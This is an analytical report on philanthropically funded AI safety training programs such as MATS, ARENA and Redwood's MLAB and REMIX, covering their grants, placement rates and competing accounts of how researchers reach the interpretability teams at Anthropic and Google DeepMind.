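# Philanthropically funded training programs as a source of researchers for AI interpretability teams

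## The programs, the teams and the money

Interpretability research explains what a neural network computes by examining its internals. A company trains a language model by adjusting billions of numbers until the model's outputs are good. No engineer writes down the procedure the model ends up using, so interpretability researchers try to work it out afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to identify the specific features and circuits that produce a network's behavior. A feature is roughly something the network represents, such as whether a word is a person's name, and a circuit is a group of components that together carry out part of the computation.

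Since late 2021, philanthropic grants have paid for a few training programs, run outside the AI companies, that teach interpretability and other kinds of AI safety research. Some trainees now work on the interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or at startups. It is less clear how many do, and how much the programs helped them get there.

In one example of interpretability work, researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studied how GPT-2-small completes a sentence. Given the words "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to", this small language model, which OpenAI released in 2019, predicts "Bob". The researchers looked for the attention heads responsible (attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in a text to another) and worked out what role each one plays. The basic method in such work is to change one feature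 of the input or one internal part of the network, hold everything else fixed, and run the network again to see whether the answer changes. When the researchers removed the influence of the circuit of heads they had found, the model could still do the task surprisingly well, because other heads changed their behavior to compensate, and the researchers could not explain why those heads did so.

Experiments like this need no access to a company's best models. Redwood asked applicants to its own interpretability program to know some Python, a standard machine learning library and linear algebra, but did not require experience in the field. This makes it plausible that a few weeks of training could turn a programmer or a physicist into a contributor, but also that the same person could have become one without the training.

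The main employers are the interpretability teams at two companies that build frontier models, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, publishes much of its team's work in a series called Transformer Circuits. Google DeepMind's team is most closely associated with the researcher Neel Nanda. ARENA, one of the training programs, credits both teams with advancing the field. Startups that specialize in interpretability, of which Goodfire is the best known, also employ researchers. The occupation has no clear boundary. Nanda's approach, as MATS describes it to applicants, starts from a safety problem and uses whatever tool fits, which may mean analyzing a model's internals or just reading its written reasoning. Any count of interpretability researchers depends on whether it includes people who mostly do the latter.

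### The programs

Redwood Research ran two of the early programs. The first, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), offered three weeks of intense instruction with all expenses covered, according to Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure's *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.) Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, on top of lectures and readings, according to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*. The second program, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), followed in the winter of 2022–23 and was the only one of the larger programs devoted entirely to interpretability. MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, and ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator,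 are still running.

| Program | First run | Length | Format | Size | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB | January 2022 | 3 weeks | Course | 28 in the first round, about 40 places in the second | Machine learning skills for alignment research | Redwood Research |
| REMIX | Winter 2022–23 | A month or more | A week of training, then research in small groups | 30–50 expected | Explaining how small language models do particular tasks; training and possibly hiring researchers | Redwood Research |
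| MATS | Late 2021 | 10–12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6–12 months | Fellowship under a mentor | 120 in summer 2026 | Research in alignment, security, governance and related areas | MATS |
| ARENA | By early 2023 | 4–5 weeks | Course ending in a one-week project | About 30 | Machine learning engineering for AI safety | ARENA |

Four others come up less often in the histories of interpretability researchers:

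- LASR Labs puts participants in teams of three or four in London for 13 weeks to write a paper under a supervisor.
- SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, matches part-time participants, mostly remote, with mentors who propose projects.
- PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) began as a summer fellowship for people from other sciences who wanted to work on AI safety.
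- AI Safety Camp, which dates from 2018, gathers part-time teams online around a project leader's proposal.

Some of these programs are courses that teach skills, and others are research fellowships meant to produce something new. In ARENA's course, participants work in pairs through exercises prepared by staff, with one week on transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and interpretability, and spend the last week replicating or extending existing research. MATS, a fellowship, places each fellow in a stream, the group that works under one mentor or set of mentors. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, usually write a research plan midway and present their results at the end. Those who do well can apply for the extension, and MATS reports that about 80% of recent applicants got it. REMIX had elements of both, since participants went from a week of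 set exercises to experiments whose answers nobody knew.

Outsiders can trace the results of a fellowship much more easily than those of a course. A fellowship tends to produce a paper that names both the fellow and the mentor, whereas people who take a course mostly gain skills and acquaintances. The mentor may also work for a company that is hiring. The mentors MATS advertised for summer 2026 included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Goodfire. Some people take a course and then do a fellowship. ARENA lists places at MATS and LASR Labs among its alumni's achievements, so a researcher who did ARENA, then MATS, then joined a lab will appear in the success stories of both programs.

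### Who paid

The dominant grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It advises donors on which grants to make. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that it had directed more than $4 billion since 2014 and that its close partner was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

Open Philanthropy's support for MATS began with $195,000 for what it then described as a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. The money went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that handled the program's finances in its first years. For the second cohort, Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program* added talks, workshops and connections with researchers in Berkeley to the description. Open Philanthropy named interpretability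 only later, alongside alignment and governance, in its description of a May 2024 grant (Open Philanthropy, 2024) and in *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024). None of these descriptions lists staffing a company's interpretability team as a goal. Open Philanthropy's stated aim in funding ARENA came closest, but it was only that participants should contribute to alignment "in technical roles".

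Open Philanthropy first listed the 2025 ARENA grant as £817,200, about $1 million. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* (2025) lists the amount after an increase in May 2025, which is used below.

| Program or organization | Awarded | Amount | Grantmaker and recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, first cohort | November 2021 | $195,000 | Open Philanthropy to BERI |
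| MATS, second cohort | April 2022 | $1,008,127 | Open Philanthropy to BERI |
| MATS, third cohort | November 2022 | $2,047,268 and $1,538,000 | Open Philanthropy to BERI; Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support |
| MATS, fourth cohort | June 2023 | $428,942 and $1,240,840 | Open Philanthropy to BERI; Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support |
| MATS | November 2023 | $2,641,368 and $732,631 | Open Philanthropy to BERI; Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support |
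| MATS | May 2024 | $2,381,609 | Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support |
| MATS, programs 6.0 and 7.0 | June 2024 | $3,382,029 | Open Philanthropy to MATS Research |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $9,420,000 | Open Philanthropy to Redwood |
| Redwood Research | August 2022 | $10,700,000 | Open Philanthropy to Redwood |
| Redwood Research | After August 2022 | $5,300,000 | Open Philanthropy to Redwood |
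| ARENA | February 2023 | $18,800 | Open Philanthropy to ARENA |
| ARENA | 2023 | $223,569 and $146,165 | Open Philanthropy to Conjecture, the company that hosted it; Open Philanthropy to AI Safety Support |
| ARENA | July 2024 | $318,272 | Open Philanthropy to ARENA |
| ARENA | January 2025 | $1,037,061 | Good Ventures to ARENA |

The MATS grants in the table total about $15.6 million. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20.0 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025 alone, 96% of the roughly $20.9 million in cash donations that year. The ARENA grants total about $1.7 million, a twentieth of what the same funders gave MATS. The gap is due partly to the programs' sizes and partly to what each one pays for. ARENA covers travel, housing and food but pays no stipend, whereas MATS offers each fellow in its January 2027 cohort a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 worth of computing,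 in addition to housing and meals.

Redwood's $25.4 million was general support for an organization that mainly did its own research, so not all of it should be counted as training money. The grant descriptions do not divide it between research and teaching. The first MLAB came just after the 2021 grants, and REMIX fell within the 18 months that the August 2022 grant covered, so the money very probably helped pay for both.

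Other donors matter less, at least for MATS. In 2024 and 2025 they included Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are entrepreneurs ($584,000), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($289,000), the Foresight Institute ($70,000) and the Cooperative AI Foundation ($68,294). BERI gave about $1.95 million over the two years, though some of that may well have come from Open Philanthropy, since BERI had received $2.6 million for MATS in late 2023. Among the smaller programs, PIBBSS received $1,686,290 for its 2025 summer fellowship, according to Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

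The AI companies gave MATS computing credits and access to their products rather than cash. MATS values Anthropic's gift in 2024 at $35,000, Google's in 2025 at $100,000 and OpenAI's in 2026 at $120,000. These sums are tiny compared with the grants. The companies also contribute their employees' time as mentors, which isn't counted in a list of donations and may be worth much more than the credits.

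### Placement rate and alumni share

People arguing about these programs often cite two percentages that are easy to confuse. A program's placement rate is the share of its alumni who hold a given kind of job. A team's alumni share is the share of its members who attended a given program. The same people can be in the numerator of both, but the denominators differ.

Suppose that a program has 200 alumni and that 10 of them work on one company's interpretability team, which has 20 members. The placement rate at that team is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The alumni share is 10 out of 20, or 50%. Someone who hears only the first number will conclude that the program hardly ever leads to such a job, and someone who hears only the second will conclude that the team could hardly exist without the program. In general:

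alumni share = placement rate × (number of alumni ÷ size of the team)

As a program grows, its alumni can make up a larger share of a team while each participant's chance of joining that team stays the same or falls. A small program can also have a high placement rate but supply few of a team's members. If four of a program's eight alumni join a team of 40, the placement rate is 50%, but they make up only 10% of the team.

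The share of a team that comes from a training program can be much larger than the share of the program's trainees who join that team, because the programs train far more people than a team employs. MATS had trained more than 450 researchers by the start of 2026. Even if every member of a 30-person team had trained there, they would have made up less than 7% of its trainees.

Placement rates also depend heavily on which jobs count. MATS states that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and LASR Labs gives 90% for AI safety and security. Both categories take in far more than interpretability, let alone interpretability at two particular companies. A narrower figure is available for the first MLAB, from which Redwood itself hired three of the 28 participants, or 11%. (About two thirds of the 28 were students who could not take a job right away,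 so the rate among those who could was higher.)

A high share of alumni on company teams would be necessary to make a strong case that grant money supplied the researchers whom companies later hired, but it would not be enough. The programs select their participants. MATS, for example, tests applicants on reasoning and coding, and then mentors rank them. If those admitted were already the people most likely to get such jobs, their later success is at least partly a selection effect, meaning that it reflects whom the program admitted rather than what it did for them. Settling the question would require knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people had the program not existed or not admitted them. The programs could have made no difference to a team that is half alumni, if the company would have hired those people anyway, and still account for the only two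 alumni on another team, if both were physicists who would otherwise have stayed in physics.

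## The case that the programs supplied the lab teams

People who believe that the programs supplied the lab teams mostly argue that there is a shortage of supervision rather than of clever applicants. A company can't easily tell from a résumé which programmers or physicists will be good at interpretability research, and its senior researchers have little time to find out. A fellowship uses grant money to test them. A beginner spends several months on a project under an experienced researcher and finishes with a paper and a reference from someone the company already trusts.

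Three people involved in the programs have publicly made much of this case. Asya Bergal works on the team at Coefficient Giving that funds MATS. Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and mentors a MATS stream, so he both trains fellows and hires researchers. All three have reasons to view the programs favorably, but they also know things about hiring that outsiders don't.

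### What employers look for

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS conducted 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. It concluded that employers rely most on having worked with a candidate or on a strong endorsement from a colleague they trust, and give less weight to credentials, job interviews and even publications.

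MATS traces this to the limited time of senior staff. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so an organization may have the money for another post and still be unable to take on a beginner. It hires people who can already work with little help, and it wants to be sure of them because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. A reference helps only if the employer knows how much the referee's praise is worth. According to MATS, academic letters help little because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Praise from a known AI safety researcher carries more weight, and MATS calls such references calibrated. In its view, fellowships became hiring pipelines because they let someone whose judgement employers trust watch a candidate work for months.

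Kidd adds that fellowships train the kind of researcher employers most often want. In a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, he described earlier interviews with 31 lab leads and hiring managers. MATS used them to define a category it calls iterators, researchers who advance an existing line of experiments without necessarily founding a new one. Kidd said that iterators make up most of the people working in AI safety and most of the hiring needs, and he gave Nanda as an example. A few months under a mentor with an existing research agenda is a natural way to train an iterator. MATS also chooses its mentors largely on ratings from 20 to 40 senior researchers, strategists and heads of organizations, so fellows tend to work on problems that the field's leaders, some of them employers, think worthwhile.

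The interviews are good evidence of how people who hire describe their own habits, but weaker evidence about interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, since the interviewees came from across AI safety and included some people in governance. MATS, which had an obvious interest in the answer, calls the result a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and does not say how many interviewees put references first.

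Some of what MATS heard weakens the case, which is a reason to take the rest seriously. AI companies mostly choose their own engineers, who already know the company's systems, for jobs putting safety techniques into products, so outside fellows are at a disadvantage. Employers also complained that a three-month project is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. If they are right, a mentor's reference after 12 weeks is less informative than the argument requires, and the longer extension matters more.

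### How Nanda's stream produces a candidate

In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, Nanda said he tells people who email him for mentorship that he mentors mainly through MATS. In the round that opened in August 2025, he asked each applicant to his MATS stream to pick a problem in mechanistic interpretability, work on it for about 12 hours and at most 20, and send him a write-up. He wanted a clear hypothesis with the evidence for and against it, and he said the ideal application would teach him something new.

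The programs admit people whom a company might overlook because of their credentials. Nanda listed the backgrounds of 33 fellows from his four most recent cohorts. Nine were pursuing or had recently finished doctorates in machine learning. The others included seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a neuroscientist. In the cohort under way at the time, five of his eight fellows had started with very little experience of mechanistic interpretability.

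About 32 applicants go on to a paid, five-week online exploration phase. For the first three weeks they work part-time, reading, attending talks and trying projects that take a few days each. In the last two they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint, and Nanda chooses about eight people for the next phase, based largely on that sprint. Ha (2025), in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, gave the same numbers for the following round and explained that the stream takes applications early to make room for this phase, which other MATS streams don't have. Applications for that round closed on December 23 and the research phase was to end on August 21, almost eight months later, which is longer than most employers would spend assessing an entry-level candidate.

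The eight then work in person for 12 weeks, again in pairs, and each pair writes a paper. Nanda meets each pair for an hour and a half a week, six hours in total, which he says he can fit into one evening. He can do this alongside a full-time job because the fellows write the code, which he often doesn't read. He supplies what researchers call research taste, a sense of which problem to choose, which experiment would settle a question and when to give up on an idea. Research taste develops slowly because it can take months to learn whether a project was a good idea, but someone who has it can use it to guide others in a short meeting.

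Nanda says the typical fellow in his stream publishes at least one paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference. He told 80,000 Hours that a paper is "a portable credential", because people who recognize good work don't much care where the author did it. He also advised job seekers to make sure that somebody at the company knows their research, and a fellow whose mentor works there already has such a contact. Many fellows stay for the extension, when they finish the paper and sometimes write another. By the end, Nanda has seen the fellow choose problems, respond to bad results and write up conclusions, which is roughly what the employers MATS interviewed wanted a referee to have seen.

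Mentors sometimes hire fellows themselves. Nanda has hired at least two of his former fellows, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels, onto his team at Google DeepMind. Conmy has since moved to Anthropic and now mentors a stream. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he will interview people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda does not take, so Nanda's stream can help even people it turns away. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who got no further than the exploration phase found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprint projects.

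But Nanda also says that Conmy and Engels each had several good interpretability papers before they joined his stream. Both said he still helped them a fair amount, but a company could have found either of them by reading their work. The argument is more persuasive for the undergraduates and software engineers, who had little to show an employer when they applied.

Much of the process is also selection rather than teaching. Someone who has beaten 24 of 32 people at a realistic research task has given an employer useful evidence of their ability, even if the next 12 weeks taught them nothing. Defenders of the programs can accept this, because a program that brings a talented undergraduate to the attention of a company that would never have noticed them has supplied a researcher, whether or not it taught them much.

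### Seven of about 50

In August 2025 Nanda told prospective applicants that seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at frontier labs. He had mentored about 50 people by then, so the placement rate was about 14%. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours that year, used the same two numbers but described the seven as doing important work at frontier AI companies. Nanda's wording is more useful here because it specifies interpretability research.

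For such a specialized job, 14% is high. Nanda's team had about eight members at the time, and he estimated that Anthropic's interpretability team had 25 or more. He did not say that all seven people worked on those two teams, but if they did, they made up about a fifth of the combined membership. That would be a large contribution from one mentor working with about eight new fellows every six months. This comparison is probably the best single piece of evidence that the programs matter to lab teams.

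The placement rate depends a good deal on who is counted. Nanda said in the interview that he was supervising about 16 people, twice his usual number, because earlier fellows had stayed on. If the 50 included all of them, only 34 had finished, and the rate among those who could have taken a job was about 21%. But the 50 can't include everyone who went through an exploration phase, since two rounds of 32 would already exceed it. If a quarter of the people who start the exploration phase reach the research phase, and 14% of those get a lab interpretability job, then a person starting the exploration phase has about a 3.5% chance of getting one by that route. The stream therefore produces roughly one such hire for each research-phase cohort of eight. A single job offer moves the placement rate by about two percentage points.

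According to his MATS profile for the winter 2027 cohort (*Neel Nanda*), Nanda has now worked with about 60 fellows. (Another passage in the profile puts his alumni at about 50, which may be an older figure or may exclude people still in the program.) The profile does not update the number of lab hires. If that number were still seven, the rate would have fallen from 14% to about 12%. Keeping it at 14% would take eight or nine hires. Conmy's move would not change the total, because he went from one frontier lab to another.

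Applying the 14% to MATS as a whole would be a mistake. Kidd said that about 26% of the cohort under way in January 2026 was working on interpretability. If that share had held since the beginning, about 116 of the 446 people who had been through MATS by then would have worked on interpretability, and Nanda's rate would imply 16 hires at frontier labs. The true number could well be lower. Nanda had supervised more than 30 MATS papers by August 2025, and MATS credited its fellows with more than 150 around January 2026, so his stream produced roughly a fifth of the papers with about a ninth of the fellows. Unlike most mentors, he also has jobs to offer on his own team. But the estimate would miss any fellows from other streams, such as those on AI control or evaluations, who moved into interpretability later.

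### Bergal's argument and the survey

Bergal makes a broader claim that is not specific to interpretability or AI companies. In March 2026 she argued that capacity building, her term for work that brings more talented people into preventing global catastrophes, is among the most valuable things a person in the field can do. She reasons that someone who takes some time away from research to persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it nearly doubles their own lifetime achievement, because there are then two careers instead of one. She acknowledges that this depends on how good the research would have been and on whether such persuasion works. Most of her evidence is about the second question.

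The main evidence is two surveys that her team ran in 2020 and 2023, partly to evaluate its own grants. Each covered a few hundred people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including employees of AI companies, staff of technical and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked respondents to name the four most important influences on their current career path, without offering a list to choose from. In 2023, 60% named at least one program or organization that the team was funding.

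| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| MLAB or REMIX (also counted under Redwood) | 7 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

*AI safety fieldbuilding*, a later article from 80,000 Hours, repeats the result less precisely. It says that over 60% of several hundred people in the field cited a specific field-building project as one of the most important factors in how they chose their path. In Bergal's more exact account, the respondents included people who had not yet settled in the field, and the survey covered catastrophic risk in general, of which AI safety was the largest part. The article relies on the same survey, so it does not independently confirm the result. 80,000 Hours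 is also one of the projects that respondents named most often, and Bergal commented on a draft of the article.

An open question like this is less likely to suggest answers than a checklist of programs, but the answers still depend on each alumnus's own judgement of what made the difference. More importantly for lab teams, the 60% comes mostly from student groups, career advice and conferences. These may explain why someone took up AI safety, but they don't show that a fellowship got anyone a job at Anthropic.

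The 2% for MATS also does not show that MATS had little effect. Most of the 329 respondents had presumably never attended, and the program was less than two years old at the start of 2023. Six mentions would be an impressive result if 12 of the respondents had been through MATS, but a poor one if 100 had.

Defenders of the programs can draw a stronger case from the survey by treating a career as a series of steps. A student group interests someone in AI safety, a course teaches the basic skills, a fellowship leads to a paper, and a company then hires the author. Gabriel Wu, whose career Bergal recounts, went from a Harvard student group to REMIX, then to an internship at Redwood, and then to OpenAI. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which step deserves the credit, since philanthropic grants often helped pay for several of them. The view is reasonable, but it makes it harder to test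 whether the programs supplied the lab teams, because almost anyone in AI safety has encountered some funded project.

Bergal also asked colleagues and others in the field for their opinions. The most telling reply came from Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood Research, who had reason to favor a different model. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more technical safety research done, and said that MATS "looks at the very least competitive". He added that a rule of thumb that would have discouraged people from working on MATS early had turned out badly wrong. However, he was judging the volume of good research, not the staffing of company teams.

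A program could also matter by speeding up a career that would have happened anyway. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal that he would probably have entered his field anyway, but that a fellowship and a grant made him useful much faster. In interpretability, a year or two could matter a lot. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that people who join a small, fast-growing field can very quickly become some of its most experienced members, for reasons largely unrelated to their ability.

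Even if a program makes someone employable, the lab team gains only if it could not have hired somebody nearly as good. 80,000 Hours argues that it often could not, because although some AI safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, only a small fraction have what the employer wants, and the best candidate is often significantly better than the next. If the same is true of interpretability teams, each additional strong candidate is very valuable. But employers MATS interviewed said that headcount limits kept some larger organizations from growing even when they had the capacity to. The programs can't enlarge a team with a fixed number of posts, though they can change who fills those posts and how good those people are.

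Advocates do not usually claim full credit for everyone they trained. 80,000 Hours estimates that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety online, now work full-time in the field. It assumes the courses made each of them about 10% more likely to join, and so credits BlueDot with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. On the same assumption, Nanda's stream would get credit for 0.7 of seven researchers. The figure for his stream is very likely higher, since his fellows get months of supervision, a paper and a reference, while BlueDot's students mostly get a course. At 50%, the stream would have added three or four people to the labs over about three years, which is still a good result for one evening of work a week.

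## The case that the researchers came by other routes

An employee of Google DeepMind gave that one evening a week, and the rival view starts from facts like this. It holds that the lab teams are older than the programs and have mostly recruited without them, through channels such as personal contacts, universities and other teams in the same company. When a fellow does join a lab team, a lab employee has often taught that fellow. Donors paid for stipends, housing and desks, which a rich company could have paid for instead.

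### Older ways in

Chris Olah, the research lead of Anthropic's interpretability team, previously led an interpretability team at OpenAI. In a job posting, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, Anthropic traces its team's current research partly to work that members did before they joined, including Activation Atlases, Multimodal Neurons and the original Circuits thread, a series of articles about the inner workings of image-recognition networks. All of this work came out before MATS admitted its first cohort in late 2021. The people who did it learned interpretability without the programs and started much of the research that the programs later taught.

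Olah had few credentials himself. He dropped out of university, began machine learning research on his own and eventually got an internship at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, according to 80,000 Hours. Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the senior Google engineer Jeff Dean considered Olah, who had sent a cold email, one of his most important hires. Philanthropy played a small part. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah recalls that the adults in his life accepted his plans once he had $100,000 from the Thiel Fellowship to work on them. The fellowship funds young people's own projects and isn't a training course.

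Olah also started Distill, an online journal devoted to explaining research unusually clearly. In the Latent Space podcast episode *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen, a researcher on the Anthropic team, agreed that newcomers begin with Olah's blog and called Distill the natural next step. He thinks interpretability is easier to enter than most AI research, partly because it has few concepts to learn. But he also mentioned MATS as a regular source of interpretability research.

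Universities supplied other researchers. When Jan Leike worked at DeepMind, he wanted its safety team to hire more people with a machine learning PhD or equivalent experience, according to *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. He advised students to publish a paper before applying for a PhD, to find a supervisor who had plenty of time for them, and to meet their future colleagues at conferences.

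Trenton Bricken followed roughly the same route in another subject. He took a doctorate in systems biology at Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Trenton Bricken*. He was writing a paper on sparsity in neural networks when he happened to meet Tristan Hume of Anthropic at a conference. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he sent Hume drafts, became Hume's resident (a trainee employed by the company) and then got a permanent job. During the same period he was a visiting researcher in Berkeley with the neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen, working on sparse coding, which describes complicated signals as combinations of a few simple elements. Anthropic's team later used the same idea to find features in language models. Bricken therefore learned one of the team's central methods from an academic, and a chance conversation helped him get hired, as a mentor's reference helps a MATS fellow. He thinks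 he would probably have applied to Anthropic anyway, but at least a year later.

Anthropic also took people from other sciences and trained them on the job. Joshua Batson, who leads its work on circuits, studied pure mathematics and then worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a biomedical research institute, according to the introduction to Batson's Stanford talk, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Olah wrote in an early recruiting message that most of the team had previously worked in fields such as physics, biology, data visualization and software engineering. In another job posting, *Resident*, Anthropic looked for people who were curious about subjects including "circuits-style interpretability", knew Python, linear algebra and calculus, and had probably taught themselves a good deal. Anthropic was offering a job, but it asked for much the same preparation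 as Redwood did from applicants to REMIX.

Some jobs call for experience that no short program could give. Anthropic looks for interpretability engineers with five to ten or more years of experience building software, and offers them $315,000 to $560,000 a year. One sample project for the role is a system for collecting and shuffling petabytes of a model's internal activity. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that working in a codebase shared by hundreds of people is a skill that is hard to learn outside a technology company. A fellow won't acquire it by spending three months on a small open model, but a program can still introduce interpretability to someone who already has it.

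Companies can also fill these posts from within. Ameisen was fine-tuning Anthropic's production models when he became interested in interpretability and switched teams. He was later lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, a major paper from the group. He told Latent Space that the most productive researchers find quick ways to test their ideas, and that people who are good at this can do it equally well in a completely different area. At Google DeepMind, Nanda invited Google engineers to apply to a small group that builds tools for the safety researchers, even if they knew nothing about machine learning. Internal moves attract less attention than fellowships because companies have much less reason to advertise them than programs have to advertise their alumni, so the public record probably overstates the importance of the programs relative to transfers.

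Some researchers came by more than one route. Josh Engels, one of the former fellows Nanda hired, had been doing a doctorate on interpretability in the physicist Max Tegmark's research group, according to MATS's *Joshua Engels (Josh)*. Nanda persuaded him to leave the doctorate a few years early. Wes Gurnee took part in MATS, finished a doctorate at MIT, where he worked with fellows from later MATS cohorts, and then joined Anthropic's interpretability team, according to MATS's *Wes Gurnee*. Both men would be included in a count of researchers who came through MATS and in a count of those who came through university doctoral programs.

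These examples show that other routes exist, but not how many people took each one. Researchers who give podcast interviews also tend to be senior. Many senior people joined their teams before the programs had many alumni, so it would be surprising if they had come through MATS. Junior staff would be a better test, but their careers are harder to trace.

### Who did the training

Even when a researcher did go through a program, a lab may deserve part of the credit. Nanda, for example, joined Anthropic after Cambridge and several research internships, and worked with Olah on the Transformer Circuits research, according to AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He then worked independently and wrote teaching materials before joining DeepMind. He learned part of his trade at Anthropic and has been teaching it to MATS fellows while employed by DeepMind. Their training therefore comes in part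 from Olah's team, which did not need MATS to exist.

Donors nevertheless paid most of the bill. Nanda's six hours of meetings a week come to 72 hours over a 12-week program. At the rates MATS is offering for January 2027, the stipends and computing for his eight fellows would cost $345,600, before housing and meals. His time would have to be worth $4,800 an hour for his contribution to match that. (This leaves out the hours he spends choosing fellows and reading drafts.)

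But the rival view is that mentors were scarcer than money. Another donor or a company could replace $345,600 fairly easily, while very few people could replace Nanda. If lab employees would have mentored roughly the same people under some other arrangement, the donors' money mattered much less than its share of the cost suggests. The labs' contribution was modest too, and it may be more accurate to say that they let their experts mentor in the programs than that they paid for the training.

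Google once tried a version of this without any outside program. James Bradbury, an engineer there, noticed unusually good technical questions online from Douglas, a McKinsey management consultant who did AI research at night. Douglas told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Google hired him partly as an experiment in pairing an enthusiastic newcomer with some of its best engineers, and that the first two or three months of mentoring taught him many of the principles he still used. A MATS fellowship lasts about as long. Douglas did not work on interpretability, but his case shows that a lab can find an outsider and train him at its own expense.

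It also shows why a program might be useful. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that the method depended on an extremely valuable engineer taking the time to find and teach one person, and suggested that companies should do it on a larger scale. A program makes that easier because its staff can handle applications, housing and pay, so the mentor only has to mentor.

MATS staff also did some of the teaching. The winter 2022–23 cohort had 58 fellows and 17 mentors, and MATS introduced a support team that coached fellows on their research and helped them when they got stuck. The mentors came from Anthropic and from nonprofits, including Redwood, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center. The labs therefore supplied only part of the mentoring, at least in that cohort, and the claim that they provided what was scarce is too strong for MATS as a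 whole, though it fits Nanda's stream much better.

Defenders of the programs also reply that the labs offered few places to beginners in 2022 and 2023. The evidence for this is indirect. The lab teams were small, and Anthropic did not begin its own safety fellowship until 2025. Bricken got in through a residency, but he found it by meeting the right person. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring* later described a new group that would apply interpretability to the company's products. The group was to consist of Arthur Conmy and one recruit, who would ideally already have some hands-on experience of interpretability research on language models. Applicants had to get that experience outside the labs, through a program, a university or their own work. As recently as January 2026, the host of The Cognitive Revolution described AI safety as hard to break into even though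 many organizations were hiring.

### The labs' own programs

AI companies were paying to train newcomers before most of the grants arrived. Google Brain had a residency that Douglas called astonishingly effective at finding good people without a strong machine learning background. OpenAI ran Scholars and Fellows programs, then replaced them with the OpenAI Residency. Its first cohort started in April 2022, the same month Open Philanthropy made its grant for the second MATS cohort. Residents are salaried employees who work with OpenAI's teams on active projects for six months, according to OpenAI's announcement of the program. OpenAI has said it didn't want to recruit only people with classical machine learning training. The residency still recruits from fields such as physics and neuroscience and pays a six-figure salary, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI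 talent from the ground up* (2025).

These residencies are good evidence that companies will pay to train people for work they need done, but weaker evidence about interpretability, because they cover AI research in general and a resident might never study a model's internals.

The Anthropic Fellows Program is closer to what the donors were funding. Anthropic announced it as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people, starting in March 2025. By autumn 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part, according to Anthropic, and each fellowship lasted four months. Fellows choose from projects pitched by mentors and aim to produce a paper or some other public result. In one interpretability project, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with Ameisen as one of their mentors, built and released a tool that traces some of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. Bricken has also been listed as a potential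 mentor, so researchers who joined Anthropic by other routes can now train newcomers through a fellowship.

OpenAI followed with its own pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, which it announced in April 2026 and scheduled to run from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows get a mentor, a stipend and computing support but no access to the company's internal systems. Interpretability was not among the seven priority areas OpenAI listed, though OpenAI said the list was incomplete. OpenAI's announcement did not include the size of the cohort or the stipend. The amounts in the table below come from Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches Paid Safety Fellowship for Independent AI Risk Research*, a summary on a news aggregator, and are less certain than the rest. The first cohort is still at work, so there are no hiring results yet.

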